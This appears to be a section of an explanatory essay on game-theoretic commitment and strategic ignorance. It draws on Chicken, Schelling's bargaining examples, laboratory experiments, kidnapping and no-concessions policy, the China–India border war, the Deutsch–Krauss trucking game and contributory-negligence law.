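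The second driver has even more reason to look if what she will see depends partly on chance. Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, compared two kinds of competition. In what they call a contest, a rival can pay to see the first competitor's effort, such as how much a pressure group has spent on lobbyists. The rival can work this out himself, so he never pays, and the first competitor gains nothing by moving first, however small the fee. In a tournament, the rival can pay to see the result of the effort, such as how far another long jumper has jumped. Luck affects the distance, so he can't work it out himself. If the fee is small enough, he pays, and the first competitor keeps the full advantage of moving first.

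By the same reasoning, a driver has more reason to look if the other driver's brakes may have failed by accident than if he could only have disabled them on purpose, because she can try to work out what a calculating opponent will do but not whether his brake fluid has leaked.

Other economists have disagreed about how far the problem extends. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) found that, except in games with special coincidences in the payoffs, at least one of the outcomes possible with perfect observation remains possible with a small amount of noise. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Várdy, 2013) extended the pessimistic result about fees to many standard models of competition between firms, where the payoffs are the same as if the follower could not see the leader. But it also found that commitment regains its value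 if players are not perfectly rational, for instance if they sometimes make mistakes and make serious ones less often than minor ones. In Pelosse's *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, the follower can pay more for a clearer view and less for a blurred one. The leader can then keep the whole advantage by acting partly at random, as long as he was the more likely winner to begin with.

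In experiments, the first mover has fared better than Bagwell's argument predicts. Huck and Müller (2000), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had people play four versions of a game like one of Bagwell's examples, varying the quality of the signal the second player received about the first player's move. Among players with some experience of the game, they found no support for Bagwell's result.

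### Choosing not to see in the laboratory

People will make themselves unreachable on purpose only if they notice that they can gain by it. In *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, Poulsen and Roos (2009) tested whether people notice this, using 254 participants recruited from across the University of Copenhagen. Their game was about dividing money, so its results do not carry over directly to Chicken. Two players had 100 points to share, and the first demanded some number of points before the second did. If the demands added up to 100 or less, each player got what they had demanded. Otherwise, both got nothing.

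A second player who sees the first demand is in a weak position, because if the first player asks for 99, she can have only 1 point or nothing. If she can't see the demand, he can't force that choice on her, and an equal split is the obvious aim for both. Poulsen and Roos therefore let the second player decide beforehand whether she would see the demand. In one version, with 72 people, the first player learned her decision before he made his demand. In a second, with 44, he knew that she had decided but not what. In a third, with 64, she decided only after he had made his demand. The remaining 74 played a version in which she always saw it. Everybody played 15 rounds in the same role, and the computer paired them at random each time. They earned the equivalent of about $31 on average, including a fee for turning up.

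In the version where the first player learned of the second player's decision, she should refuse to look. Fewer than 40% of second players refused in the first round, but the share rose by about 3.5 percentage points a round, to more than 85% by the end. In the other two versions where she had a choice, the first player didn't know her decision, so refusing could not affect his demand and she should look. Most second players looked from the start. On average, 18% refused when they decided before the demand and 11% when they decided after it, and the gap between those two versions closed over time.

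The table gives average demands and earnings in the two versions where the second player decided before the demand.

| Did the first player know her decision? | Her decision | His demand | Her demand | He earned | She earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not to look | 49.6 | 50.2 | 46.1 | 46.3 |
| Yes | To look | 63.3 | 42.8 | 45.9 | 31.2 |
| No | Not to look | 59.9 | 49.0 | 23.8 | 21.4 |
| No | To look | 59.9 | 43.6 | 46.6 | 33.7 |

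When the first player knew that the second would not look, he asked for exactly 50 in 343 of 382 cases, and she did so in 337. She earned about 15 points more than the second players who looked. People chose whether to look, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but second players in a version where they had to look also earned only 34.6. When she secretly refused to look, like a driver who breaks his own receiver and doesn't tell anyone, the first player asked for about 60 and she asked for about half, so they often got nothing.

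In theory, a first player who knew that the second would look should have demanded nearly everything, but the average demand was 63. In the version where second players always saw the demand, many responded to a greedy one by deliberately asking for too much, so that both players got nothing. About 22% asked for more than 35 when the first player had demanded 65, and 70% asked for more than 20 when the demand was 80. First players therefore had good reason to be moderate, and their moderation meant that second players lost less by looking than they otherwise would have.

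In *Learning to Make Strategic Moves*, an earlier paper on the same experiment, Poulsen (2007) suggested that learning was slow because people are used to thinking of information as good, as it is in most everyday decisions, and have to unlearn this when it starts to cost them money. That fits Poulsen and Roos's finding that second players were more likely to refuse to look the more they had earned by refusing in earlier rounds. Fairness may also have made refusing easier to learn. Poulsen pointed out that the second player was asking only for an equal share, so she had no need to fear the first player's resentment, and her own wish for a fair division gave her another reason to refuse.

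The experiment tests the first of the two benefits in the bridge example, cancelling the other side's first move. The second player could refuse to see a demand, but she could not announce one of her own and then stop listening. Cancelling helped her a good deal in the money game because the players could split the money equally, and neither could gain by departing from that split. In Chicken, the equal outcome is for both drivers to yield, but a driver who expects the other to yield would rather go on.

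## Staying out of reach of threats

The players in Copenhagen who refused to look at a greedy demand protected themselves from the other side's first move. A threat is also a first move, and ignorance can protect against it in much the same way. In Schelling's example, a parent says, "Stop crying or I'll give you something to cry about." The threat has no effect if the child is crying too loudly to hear it, and Schelling adds that children sometimes seem to know this.

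A threat like this needs a commitment, because the person who made it would rather not carry it out once it has failed. He has a reason to commit himself only if he expects the threat to work.

Suppose that custom favours the first driver, so he will go on and the second driver will yield unless something changes. She can try to reverse this by binding herself to drive onto the bridge if he does, and sending him a message to say so. The standard payoffs show the choice he faces, with his payoff first in each pair and hers second.

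```
Does the second driver bind herself?
|
+-- No:  he goes on, she yields ................ +1, -1
|
+-- Yes: does the message reach him in time?
         |
         +-- Yes: he yields, she goes on ....... -1, +1
         |
         +-- No:  he goes on, they crash ...... -10, -10
```

If she is sure that he will hear, she expects +1 instead of −1, so she binds herself. If she is sure that he won't, she expects −10 from binding herself, so she leaves things as they are and he crosses first. In between, she faces the same odds as the first driver in the fog, and binding herself is worthwhile only if the message has more than about an 82% chance of reaching him. So he doesn't have to be completely deaf to stop her. A radio that fails one time in four is enough, provided she knows about it.

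### Deaf in time, and known to be deaf

He has to be out of reach before she binds herself. Once she has, he will yield and lose 1 if he hears her message, but he will drive into her and lose 10 if he has just switched off his radio. Schelling wrote that it does no good to be "out of town, when the messenger arrives with the committed threat".

She also has to know that he can't hear, or she will bind herself as if he could. A driver whose radio has failed without her knowing is 9 units worse off than one who hears the threat and gives in.

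Schelling thought that a person who destroys the line of communication may deter a threat even if he obviously did it for that reason. He may also deter one by seeming unable to understand threats, or too obstinate to heed them. Real ignorance or obstinacy may be best because it is more convincing, but if it fails to convince the other side, both sides lose.

Being unable to hear a threat protects someone less if he can guess what it would have been. If the first driver can't hear, but thinks there is more than a one in ten chance that the second driver has bound herself, he should yield, just as if he had heard her. He can work out what she wants because there is only one thing she could want from him. A witness in custody is better protected. As Schelling points out, the witness may guess that somebody will punish him for the wrong testimony, but he doesn't know what false story to tell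 unless instructions reach him.

Once a threat has failed, both sides would like to cancel it before anyone has to carry it out. Schelling describes this stage as awkward even when they can talk, because different ways of cancelling the threat lead to different outcomes and the two sides may not agree on one. If the target has cut off communication, they can't discuss it at all.

### Isabella, the debt collector and the riot troops

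In Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*, Angelo rules in place of the absent Duke and intends to execute a prisoner named Claudio. Claudio's sister Isabella comes to plead for his life. Angelo is attracted to her and offers to spare Claudio if she sleeps with him, and when she refuses he threatens to have Claudio tortured. Schelling argues that her visit created this threat. Angelo has no interest in the torture itself, but threatening it becomes useful once he meets someone who would give up a great deal to prevent it. Isabella would have been safer if he had never learned who she was, but she could not have pleaded for her brother from a distance.

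A business can avoid threats and pleas by hiring somebody else to deal with the people who might make them. Schelling mentions firms that give their unpaid bills to a collection agency. The debtors still receive the firm's demands, but the firm no longer hears their pleas and threats. Debtors can still plead with the agency, so the arrangement also depends on the agency having less reason than the firm to give way. Rotating watchmen, or pairing them at random, protects them from threats because a criminal can't tell in advance whom to frighten.

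Schelling's most detailed example is a riot. The local police have to live among the rioters afterwards, so a crowd that knows them can threaten them with ostracism or violence without saying anything. Soldiers from elsewhere are harder to threaten this way, because they will be leaving and may not understand the local signals or even the language. He suggests that this may have given some protection to the federal troops President Eisenhower sent to Little Rock, Arkansas, in 1957 to enforce the desegregation of a school.

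The crowd also has to see that its threats are not getting through. If it believes they are, it may commit itself to carrying them out. Schelling therefore wants the soldiers to keep moving, so that they don't become acquainted with any part of the crowd. They should catch nobody's eye, not blush at the jeers, and act as if they can't tell one rioter from another, even if one has been making himself conspicuous. The soldiers are only pretending not to hear, and one who loses his temper shows the crowd which insults affect him.

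Other people can hear a threat but have no way to obey it. Schelling noticed that some trucks carried signs saying that the driver did not control the alarm and the locks, and he thought the time lock on a bank vault served much the same purpose. With a secret ballot, a voter can obey a threat but cannot prove that he has. There is no point in threatening him, since nobody can know how he voted when deciding whether to punish him. Schelling stresses that the secrecy has to be compulsory, because somebody could force a voter to show his ballot if he were allowed to show it.

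### Families who cannot pay

A kidnapper threatens to harm one person in order to get money from others, so he has to be able to reach those others. In a footnote, Schelling made the "perhaps impractical suggestion" of preventing this with a law to confine all of the victim's interested friends and relatives as soon as a kidnapping occurred. The law would have to be well known to deter anybody. A kidnapper who learned of it only after seizing somebody would have a hostage and nobody to demand a ransom from, which might be very dangerous for the hostage. The law would also do little good if the kidnapper could demand the money from the victim's employer instead.

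A criminal can benefit when the supposed victim is the one out of reach. At a 2021 seminar at Chatham House, a policy institute in London, Tim Lambon of the security company Crisis24 described what he called virtual kidnapping. In his example, a man in a Mexican hotel got a call at night from someone who claimed to be a local police commander and told him to stay in his room during a raid. The caller got his mobile number, then said that he was really from a cartel and that a gunman was watching. He sent the man by taxi to a cheap hotel, took over his WhatsApp account and made him photograph himself with one arm behind his back, to send to his family and his manager. The trick worked because his family couldn't reach him to find out that nobody had seized him.

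Italy tried a milder law than Schelling's. From 1991 it required the authorities to freeze the assets of a kidnapped person and the close family, which individual magistrates could already do if they chose. *The ransom option* in The Irish Times reports that the law also made it a crime to try to negotiate with the kidnappers. According to the official figures it cites, kidnappers took 631 people from 1969 to 1991, about 28 a year, and 38 in the six or seven years after that, about six a year.

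Most of the fall in kidnappings came too early for the law to explain it. Barbieri and Mete (2021), in *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta*, a study of the Calabrian mafia, counted 511 kidnappings in Italy between 1974 and 1984, about 46 a year, but only about ten a year between 1985 and 1994. They call the law a weak explanation and give more weight to electoral pressure on the government and changes in policing. They also give some weight to the growing attraction of the drugs trade. They think families very likely went on paying ransoms after 1991. The kidnappers of Giuseppe Soffiantini, a textile manufacturer, cut off parts of his ears and asked for ten billion lire. *Hostage freed* in The Independent reports that they released him after 237 days and got five billion, despite the freeze.

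A freeze might also change how long a kidnapping lasts. Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2012), in *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration*, modelled a kidnapper who decides each day whether to take the money on offer or wait for more. He gains by waiting if the offer is rising, but each day he has to feed and guard the hostage, who may escape or die, and the police may find them.

This simplified version uses invented numbers and leaves out any punishment. The family can raise 500,000 euros today and 10,000 more each day. The kidnapper spends 1,000 a day, and each day he has a one in 100 chance of losing the hostage and getting nothing. If he waits a day, he can expect 99% of 510,000, less 1,000, which is 503,900, so he waits. He keeps waiting until the offer reaches 890,000, after 39 days. If a freeze slows the family down to 5,000 a day, waiting a day is worth only 498,950, so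 he does better to take the 500,000 at once.

Detotto and colleagues tested the model on 134 people who survived kidnappings in Sardinia between 1960 and 2010. They expected victims whose wealth was hard to turn into cash to be held longer, and managers and entrepreneurs were held longer than professionals such as doctors and accountants. The effect of the freeze was less clear, and their first analysis found no detectable difference. When they allowed for kidnappings getting longer over the decades, a kidnapping after the law was about three times as likely to end on any given day as one before it. However, only about 17 of the 134 cases came after the law, and they left out the 28 victims who died.

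The cases after 1991 also split into two groups, one lasting no more than a few days and the other about 200 days on average. Detotto and colleagues think that some families and kidnappers hurried to finish before the police could freeze anything, while other families had to collect the money secretly from friends, which took time. If that is right, the freeze did make it harder to pay, and some hostages were held longer because of it.

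Colombia went further in 1993 with a law that banned ransom payments and threatened even a maid with prison if she failed to report a kidnapping. At Chatham House, Amy Mason, who has worked on kidnapping cases, said the law drove negotiations underground, as Italy's had done. In one case soon after it passed, the family's side told the kidnappers that payment was now illegal, and the kidnappers replied that they didn't care about that law or any other. They had probably judged that the family could still find a way to pay. The family was like a truck driver whose sign says he can't open the locks, facing a robber who thinks he can.

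### Governments that refuse concessions

The American government's policy of refusing concessions to terrorists began with President Richard Nixon's answer to a question. According to RAND's *Why the U.S. Swaps Prisoners but Doesn't Pay Ransom* (2014), gunmen were holding diplomats hostage in Sudan when Nixon said that the United States would not give in to blackmail. The hostage takers heard this on the news and murdered two Americans and a Belgian hours later. The refusal may not have caused the murders, but it came too late to deter the kidnapping. A general policy of refusal can at least be in place before the next kidnapping.

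For that to work, kidnappers must believe the refusal and care about it when they choose their victims, and both are doubtful. The United States does exchange prisoners, as the title of RAND's article says. At Chatham House, Liz Frank of the American non-profit Hostage US pointed out that many kidnappers take whoever is available, regardless of nationality. A RAND study in the 1970s found that kidnappers gained publicity and could throw governments into crisis even if nobody met their demands. It also found little correlation between a government's policy on negotiating and whether political kidnappings increased.

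Later research has mostly agreed. In RAND's *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, Brian Michael Jenkins reviewed 45 years and found little empirical evidence that the policy deters kidnappings, although one study concluded that American ransom payments would have led to more of them. Detotto and colleagues cite an estimate by political scientist Patrick Brandt and economist Todd Sandler that each concession leads to two or three more abductions.

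Both findings could be right. If kidnappers don't know or care which governments pay, a ransom from one government makes kidnapping more attractive in general. A government's refusal to pay would then protect people of every nationality a little, and its own citizens hardly more than anyone else.

Hostages from countries that refuse to pay ransom fare worse. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, a report from an American research institute, counted 90 Western hostages murdered since 2001. Americans were about one in five of all Western hostages but 41 of the 90 murdered. New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die*, a summary of the research, reports that eight in ten European Union hostages held by jihadist groups regained their freedom, compared with one in four Americans and one in three Britons.

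These figures don't separate the effect of the policy from other differences. New America says the prominence of the United States probably accounts for part of the gap, and a group that wants to punish America may kill an American whatever his government would pay. But the gap in releases is very large, and hostages from Britain, which also refuses to pay, are also released less often. The policy seems likely to explain some of the difference.

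Since 2015 the United States has been willing to talk about hostages while still refusing to pay for them. It created a special envoy for hostages after several Americans were murdered in Syria, and Mason told Chatham House that the government now engages with hostage cases while still trying to keep captors from profiting. This lets it explore other ways to get people home, but also means that threats against hostages reach someone in the government.

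### When the kidnapper stops calling

Kidnappers can go silent too. Lambon told Chatham House that they use "silence and time" as well as threats of harm to put pressure on a family. He gave no figures for how often this happens or how much it adds to the ransom. In the model of the waiting kidnapper, silence makes sense if it frightens the family into raising its offer faster than it otherwise would. With the invented numbers above, at an offer of 500,000 euros, a day of silence costs the kidnapper 1,000 in expenses and about 5,000 in risk. A week would have to add nearly 44,000 to the final offer to be worthwhile.

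The families' professional advisers respond with patience. In *Inside the ransom business* in The Conversation, Anja Shortland of King's College London describes how families and employers with kidnap insurance learn when to stand firm and how to bargain kidnappers down to a price that barely covers their costs. She reports that more than 97% of victims in professionally handled cases come home safely, and that the vast majority of insured negotiations end within a week. The short negotiations suggest that long silences are unusual in insured cases. The figures don't show that firm bargaining alone keeps people safe, because most insured victims are held by criminals who want money, and they are weak evidence about groups that want something else.

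Police negotiators first try to get a silent hostage taker talking. *Guide to Crisis Negotiations* (Wind, 1995) advises them to establish contact and then find out what he wants. In a case described in Police Magazine, officers in Washington had the telephone company seize the line to an apartment so that the man inside could speak only to the negotiator. She called five times in the first hour, and each time he picked up, listened for a second and hung up. On the sixth call he talked. One successful case from a trade magazine can't show how often persistence works.

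How much a hostage taker loses by not answering depends on what he wants. *Crisis situations*, by Browning, Brockman and colleagues, distinguishes people who take hostages to get something from people who are mainly expressing rage or some other emotion. A man who wants money or a way out needs the police to provide it. If he doesn't pick up the telephone, he avoids hearing threats but also misses any offer of safe passage. A man with no demands loses much less by not answering, because the police have less to offer him.

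A kidnapper could try to make demands while staying out of reach by accepting no replies. He would not hear the family plead, but he would also not hear that a magistrate had frozen its money, so he might hold out for a sum it could not raise. He would still have to name a place for the payment and go there or send somebody. In *Kidnap*, Shortland treats collecting the ransom without getting caught as the hardest part of the crime, and abducting somebody as relatively easy. Schelling thought it fortunate for the rest of us that an extortionist usually has to identify himself and communicate openly.

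Cesare Casella's kidnapping was one of the longest in Barbieri and Mete's records. A Calabrian gang seized him in Pavia in January 1988 and demanded eight billion lire. In August it accepted one billion, called it a first instalment and kept him. The magistrate, Vincenzo Calia, froze the family's bank accounts. After frequent contact at first, the gang fell silent for a long time, and attempts to make a second payment failed. It is unclear whether the gang meant the silence as pressure or was afraid of the police, but while it lasted the gang got no more money and Calia had no chance to catch anyone at a meeting.

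In December 1989 the kidnappers got in touch to arrange the second payment. They specified the type of car and the go-between, and on Christmas Eve they gave the location. The Carabinieri, Italy's military police, swapped the car for an identical armoured one, with one officer driving and another in the boot. When three armed men came to collect the money, the officers surprised them with sirens and gunfire and captured one, Giuseppe Strangio. He was then persuaded to send messages from prison to keep the hostage alive. Casella got free of the stake that held him on 30 January 1990, after 743 days.

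## When the tactic causes the crash

Casella's kidnappers and the magistrate could wait out a stalemate. Two drivers who have both destroyed their brakes can't.

### Why the other driver might not stop

Even if the first driver really can't stop, the tactic still depends on the second driver, and it can fail in five ways.

| What goes wrong | What the tactic needed | On the bridge |
|---|---|---|
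| She doesn't notice | She sees that he can't stop | She is looking at her phone |
| She notices too late | She sees it while she still has room to brake | The fog lifts when she is 40 metres away and needs 50 |
| She has lost control too | She can still stop | Her brakes have failed, or she has removed them |
| She doesn't believe it | His loss of control is convincing | She sees him throw out a brake pedal and thinks it is a spare |
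| She prefers the crash | She would rather yield than crash | She is driving a tank, or is too angry to care |

A more convincing display helps only when the other driver sees it but doesn't believe it. On the bridge, her disbelief has to be strong to cause a crash, because she does better to yield if she thinks there is more than a one in ten chance that he really can't stop. A better display doesn't help if she is looking at her phone and hasn't weighed the odds.

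The last failure is common in bargaining, because a side that commits itself may demand more than the other is willing to give. Schelling describes union leaders who persuade their members that the company can pay $2 an hour, although they expect it to offer $1.60. The leaders can no longer settle for less without the members turning on them, so if the company would rather sit through a strike than pay more than $1.80, the leaders have caused one. In the house example, Schelling allows that the buyer's bet might enrage the seller enough that he would keep the house out of spite. Some of the Copenhagen players similarly gave up their own points to punish a greedy demand.

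Konrad and Thum (2014) argued that a commitment by one side makes agreement less likely when two parties negotiate over a shared project and neither knows what contributing would cost the other. *To Commit or not to Commit?*, a laboratory test of their model, found that the effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for people who weren't trying only to maximize their earnings. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the danger is large, though it is easy to derive in theory.

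### How often the tactic can fail

Let *f* be the probability that the second driver fails to turn aside, for whatever reason. Committing is then worth 1 − 11*f* on average to the first driver. The truck driver only needed to do better than −1, because he was sure to lose the bridge if he braked. If both drivers would otherwise have yielded, the first driver needs to do better than 0, so committing is worthwhile only if *f* is below 1/11, or about 9%.

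If the loss from a crash is *C* instead of 10, the average becomes 1 − (1 + *C*)*f*, which is positive only if *f* is below 1/(1 + *C*). For a loss of 1,000, that limit is about 0.1%.

Small risks add up. Suppose that out of every 100 drivers, two wouldn't notice that he can't stop, two would notice too late, one would have no brakes, three wouldn't believe him and two would rather crash. Then *f* is 10%, and he loses 0.1 on average by committing himself.

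The second driver has more reason to look carefully and take doubtful evidence seriously when a crash would be worse, so *f* should fall as *C* rises. But bad brakes or fog can still keep her from stopping in time, however careful she is. If one driver in a hundred has bad brakes, the tactic loses on average whenever *C* is more than 99, even if all the other drivers yield.

### When both drivers can commit

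So far only the first driver has been able to commit himself. Now suppose each car has a lever that destroys its own brakes, and each driver must decide whether to pull it before seeing what the other has done. If only one driver pulls it, the other always sees this in time and yields. If neither does, they choose at random as before and get −0.1 each on average. The first driver's payoffs are as follows.

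| | She pulls her lever | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **He pulls his lever** | −10 | +1 |
| **He doesn't** | −1 | −0.1 |

This is Chicken again, with −0.1 in place of 0. In two of its equilibria, one driver pulls the lever and the other doesn't. In the third, each pulls it at random with some probability. Let *c* be the probability that she pulls hers. His average payoff is 1 − 11*c* if he pulls his and −0.1 − 0.9*c* if he doesn't. The two are equal when 10.1*c* = 1.1, so each driver pulls the lever about 10.9% of the time.

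Both drivers pull their levers in about 1.2% of encounters and crash. Neither does in about 79%, and 1% of those encounters end in a crash, which adds 0.8%. The total crash rate is about 2%, compared with 1% without levers, and each driver's average payoff falls from −0.1 to about −0.2. A lever helps a driver a great deal if the other driver doesn't have one, but when both have one, both are worse off than if neither did.

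Schelling's hagglers face the same danger when their letters cross in the post, since each is bound once he signs and may have signed before the other's price arrives. He thought that people who see this danger become less willing to commit themselves. The calculation is consistent with this, since a driver who was sure of committing first would always do so, while these drivers do it about one time in nine. Their caution makes crashes rare, but the levers can still cause them.

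Crashes can become more likely if the drivers can see each other's hands. Suppose that when both reach for their levers, there is a 50% chance that one finishes first and the other sees this and lets go. Reaching at the same time is now less likely to be fatal, so each driver reaches more often, about 22% of the time, and the risk of a crash rises to 2.9%. If that chance is 95%, each driver does better to reach whatever the other does, so both always reach and they crash in 5% of encounters. This is a commitment race, in which each side gains by committing before the other, and it could also arise between artificial agents.

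Levers that sometimes fail don't help either. If a lever works only half the time, each driver can pull it twice as often, and the risk of a crash is still 2%. The outcome is worse in a model by the economists Ellingsen and Miettinen, which Baliga and Sjöström (2017) describe in a draft of *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*. Two parties bargain over a prize, and an attempt to commit succeeds only with some probability. If the parties lose little enough by trying, both always try to claim everything.

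Suppose a man and a woman are dividing 100 euros. Each can try to commit to taking everything, and an attempt works 90% of the time. If neither is committed, they split the money equally. If her attempt works, he gets nothing whether he gives in or deadlocks, so he loses nothing by trying too. If her attempt fails, he gets 100 euros if his own works and 50 if it fails or he doesn't try. Both therefore always try, and they deadlock 81% of the time. Drivers are more careful because a crash is much worse for them than giving up the bridge.

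Schelling mentions two ways to keep both sides from committing themselves. Negotiators often commit themselves by making public statements they can't go back on, so if both sides fear a stalemate, they can agree to keep the talks secret. In a half-serious footnote, he also suggests that the right of way might go to the first driver who is visibly insured against every possible loss, because he would no longer have a reason to avoid an accident. The other driver couldn't do the same, since no company would insure her against a collision with him.

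### Claims to the same territory

In Baliga and Sjöström (2019), the later version of *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, two countries each hold part of a disputed territory. Either can order its army to cross the dividing line and occupy a certain amount of land, and the army can't turn back. If only one crosses, the other must concede or fight. If both cross, they go to war. Each government knows how much sanctions and damage to its reputation would hurt it if it crossed, but not how much they would hurt the other. Crossing may even benefit a government, apart from the land it gains, if a challenge is popular at home.

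This uncertainty changes who gives way. With enough of it, the game has one equilibrium instead of three, and each country challenges only if its own cost is below a certain level. When a country challenges, it claims exactly as much as the other would give up without a fight, so war breaks out only when both challenge.

A simplified example shows the model's most surprising result. The countries hold 50 square kilometres each, and a war gives either of them an even chance of winning all 100. Each country's cost of challenging is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90, measured in square kilometres, and moving first gives no military advantage. (Baliga and Sjöström assume that each extra piece of land is worth a little less than the last, which this example leaves out.)

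| Cost of war to each country | Land a country would give up to avoid it | Chance that each challenges | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 25% | 6% |
| 50 | 50 | 40% | 16% |
| 80 | 50 | 33% | 11% |

When a war costs 20, a country that fights can expect 50 − 20 = 30, so it will give up 20 rather than fight. If the other country challenges, it therefore gets 30 whether it waits or challenges too and fights. Challenging loses it only the cost of making the challenge, even if both countries challenge, and gains it 20 if the other waits. With a 75% chance that the other waits, a challenge is worth 15 before its cost, and a quarter of the possible costs of challenging are below 15.

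As the cost of war rises to 50, each country can demand more, so challenges become more tempting and wars more likely. Above 50, there is no more land to demand, and fear of a double challenge starts to deter countries. In Chicken, a worse crash always made the drivers more careful, because the prize for going on stayed the same. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that their result may explain why the Cold War had so many provocations despite the risk of nuclear war. They illustrate the idea with cases that fit but don't test it against a full record of crises.

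One of their cases is the 1962 border war between China and India. From 1958 both armies moved into remote, mostly empty mountain areas along a border that the two governments had never marked out together. Neither wanted a war. But Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, faced criticism at home for having befriended China while it repressed Tibet, and Mao Zedong was having trouble with collective farming. The historian John Garver thinks Nehru might not have felt he had to look tough on the border if China had given him a few small concessions over Tibet. The model assumes that each government chooses without knowing what the other is doing, which doesn't fit advances made over several years. The case better supports the model's other assumption, that a government can't easily withdraw its soldiers once they are in place.

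The model also gives an exception to Schelling's remark that the danger of a double commitment deters people from committing. The remark holds on the bridge, where a driver who expects the other to go on has more reason to yield. But if a war costs little and the side that moves first is much more likely to win, a country that waits may have to give up most of its land or fight at a disadvantage. If it cares more about the land it could lose than the land it could gain, then the more it expects the other side to challenge, the more reason it has to challenge.

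### Watching the other side prepare

An army needs time to prepare before it crosses a line, and its opponent may notice. Kuhle (2024), in *Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*, treats preparing and acting as separate steps. His opening example is the tennis player Andre Agassi, who could tell where Boris Becker would serve from where Becker put his tongue. In the model, two players each prepare one of two actions, get an unreliable report of what the other is preparing, and then decide whether to go ahead or start again. They fight only when both want to go ahead.

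If his reports are right three times in four and hers two times in three, they fight in about 21% of rounds, and he wins 60% of the fights. If the reports were worthless, they would fight in 25% of rounds, and if the reports were perfect, they would never fight, because one side would always see that it was going to lose. Players who forget that their opponents are also choosing when to fight are too confident, so he would expect to win 75% of the time and she would expect to win 67%.

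But if he can force a fight whenever he likes, they fight in half of all rounds, and he wins 75% of the fights because she can no longer withdraw from bad positions. Her best protection is to deceive him. If she can replace one in three of the reports he receives with a false one, the rest become useless to him, and his chance of winning falls to 50%.

Kuhle's game is a version of matching pennies, so good information prevents fights by letting the player who would lose avoid them. In Chicken, a driver who sees the other reaching for his lever gives way, which gives drivers a reason to reach for their levers. Better information can therefore make crashes more common on the bridge, as it did when the drivers could see each other's hands. The overconfidence in Kuhle's game applies more readily to Chicken. A driver who works out how likely the other is to notice his commitment, but forgets that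 she may be committing too, will underestimate *f*.

### Trucks on a one-lane road

The psychologists Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss, of Bell Telephone Laboratories, built a similar problem into a game in about 1960. Two players ran rival trucking companies, Acme and Bolt, and earned more the faster their trucks arrived. The short route included a one-lane stretch that they travelled in opposite directions, and if the trucks met there, one had to reverse. Each player also had a private route about 50% longer. They sat in separate cubicles and played 20 rounds.

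In some pairs, one or both players controlled a gate across the one-lane road. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, Acme could close its gate when Bolt's truck was on the road, make Bolt back up, and then reopen the gate and drive through. Pairs without gates soon learned to take turns and on average made a profit. Pairs with gates earned less. PsyBlog's *Negotiation In Psychology* (2023) reports that when only one player had a gate, that player did better than the other, but both did better than players in pairs with two gates.

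A gate is not quite a commitment, since a player can open it again, and a blocked truck only loses time. Still, the result for the player without a gate is surprising. On the bridge, the second driver gets −1 if only the first has a lever and about −0.2 if she has one too, so she should want one. But the −0.2 assumes that each driver pulls the lever only 10.9% of the time. If each pulls it with probability *c*, the average payoff is −10*c*² − 0.1(1 − *c*)², which is worse than −1 once *c* is above about 31%. People who pull the lever three times as often as they should would both do better if only one of them had it.

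*The Face of Bargaining*, a paper on the same kind of experiment, suggests that people might overuse such weapons because of a need to save face, which the standard payoffs leave out. A player who backs up in front of a closed gate loses a few seconds, but he may also feel humiliated and want to close his own gate in the next round.

Players in the original experiment couldn't talk to each other. Deutsch and Krauss (1962), in *Studies of interpersonal bargaining*, later gave players the chance to talk, but it made no difference, as *The Face of Bargaining* also reports. Requiring players to talk improved results only in the pairs with one gate. This suggests that a player whose line had gone dead would have lost little in most of these games.

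In *Communication and Conflict*, Krauss and Morsella write that in a later version of the trucking game, from 1966, being able to talk didn't materially help and in some cases made things worse. They describe communication as a neutral instrument that can carry threats as well as offers. In trucking games it mostly carried threats, according to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, which cites a 1983 review.

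Whether talking helps may depend on why people are in conflict. In *Between-Group Communication and Conflict Resolution in Assurance and Chicken Games*, Bornstein and Gilula had groups of three discuss a game among themselves, meet the opposing group, and then talk among themselves again before each person decided whether to help their group compete. In the Assurance game, a group had a reason to compete only if it feared that the other would, and after talking, nobody competed. In Chicken, 78% of players still competed, although both groups would have done better if nobody had. Groups may be more aggressive than single drivers, but the reason the two games had different results applies to drivers too. A promise to hold back removes the other side's reason to compete in Assurance, but in Chicken it gives the other side reason to think it can compete safely.

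## How the law treats a party that disabled itself

A player who got stuck in the trucking game lost time and a little money. After a real crash, somebody usually sues, and drivers who know how courts decide such cases can work out beforehand what a crash would cost them. The −10 in the payoff table therefore depends partly on the law.

### A pole in the road and a donkey beside it

In the English case Butterfield v Forrester (1809), Forrester was repairing his house and had put a pole across part of the road next to it. Butterfield, riding fast at twilight, hit the pole and fell off his horse. A witness said that the pole was visible from 100 yards away and that Butterfield might have avoided it if he had been riding more slowly. The court held that Butterfield had not taken ordinary care and could recover nothing, even though Forrester had obstructed the road. This became the rule of contributory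 negligence: claimants whose own carelessness helped to cause their injuries got no compensation, even if the defendant was 99% to blame.

The rule of contributory negligence should also have defeated the claim in Davies v Mann (1842). Davies had left his donkey at the side of a road with its legs fettered, so it could not get out of the way when Mann's wagon came along at a "smartish pace" and killed it. The court let Davies recover the loss because reasonable care on the wagon would still have prevented the accident. Otherwise, anybody could have driven over an animal, or a person asleep in the road, and owed nothing because the victim should not have been there. Lawyers came to call this exception the last opportunity rule or the last clear chance.

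Butterfield lost his claim and Davies won his, but in both cases the party that acted last bore the loss. Forrester had put out his pole before Butterfield rode up, and Davies had left his donkey before the wagon came.

American lawyers later refined the exception in the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the law on injuries. It gives helpless claimants more protection than inattentive ones. Suppose a careless driver has stalled on the bridge and can't get out of his car. He can recover damages if the other driver knew he was there, or would have known if she had been keeping a proper lookout. If he could still drive off but is reading a map, he can recover damages only if she actually knew he was there and had reason to realise that he hadn't noticed her.

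### The first driver's free insurance

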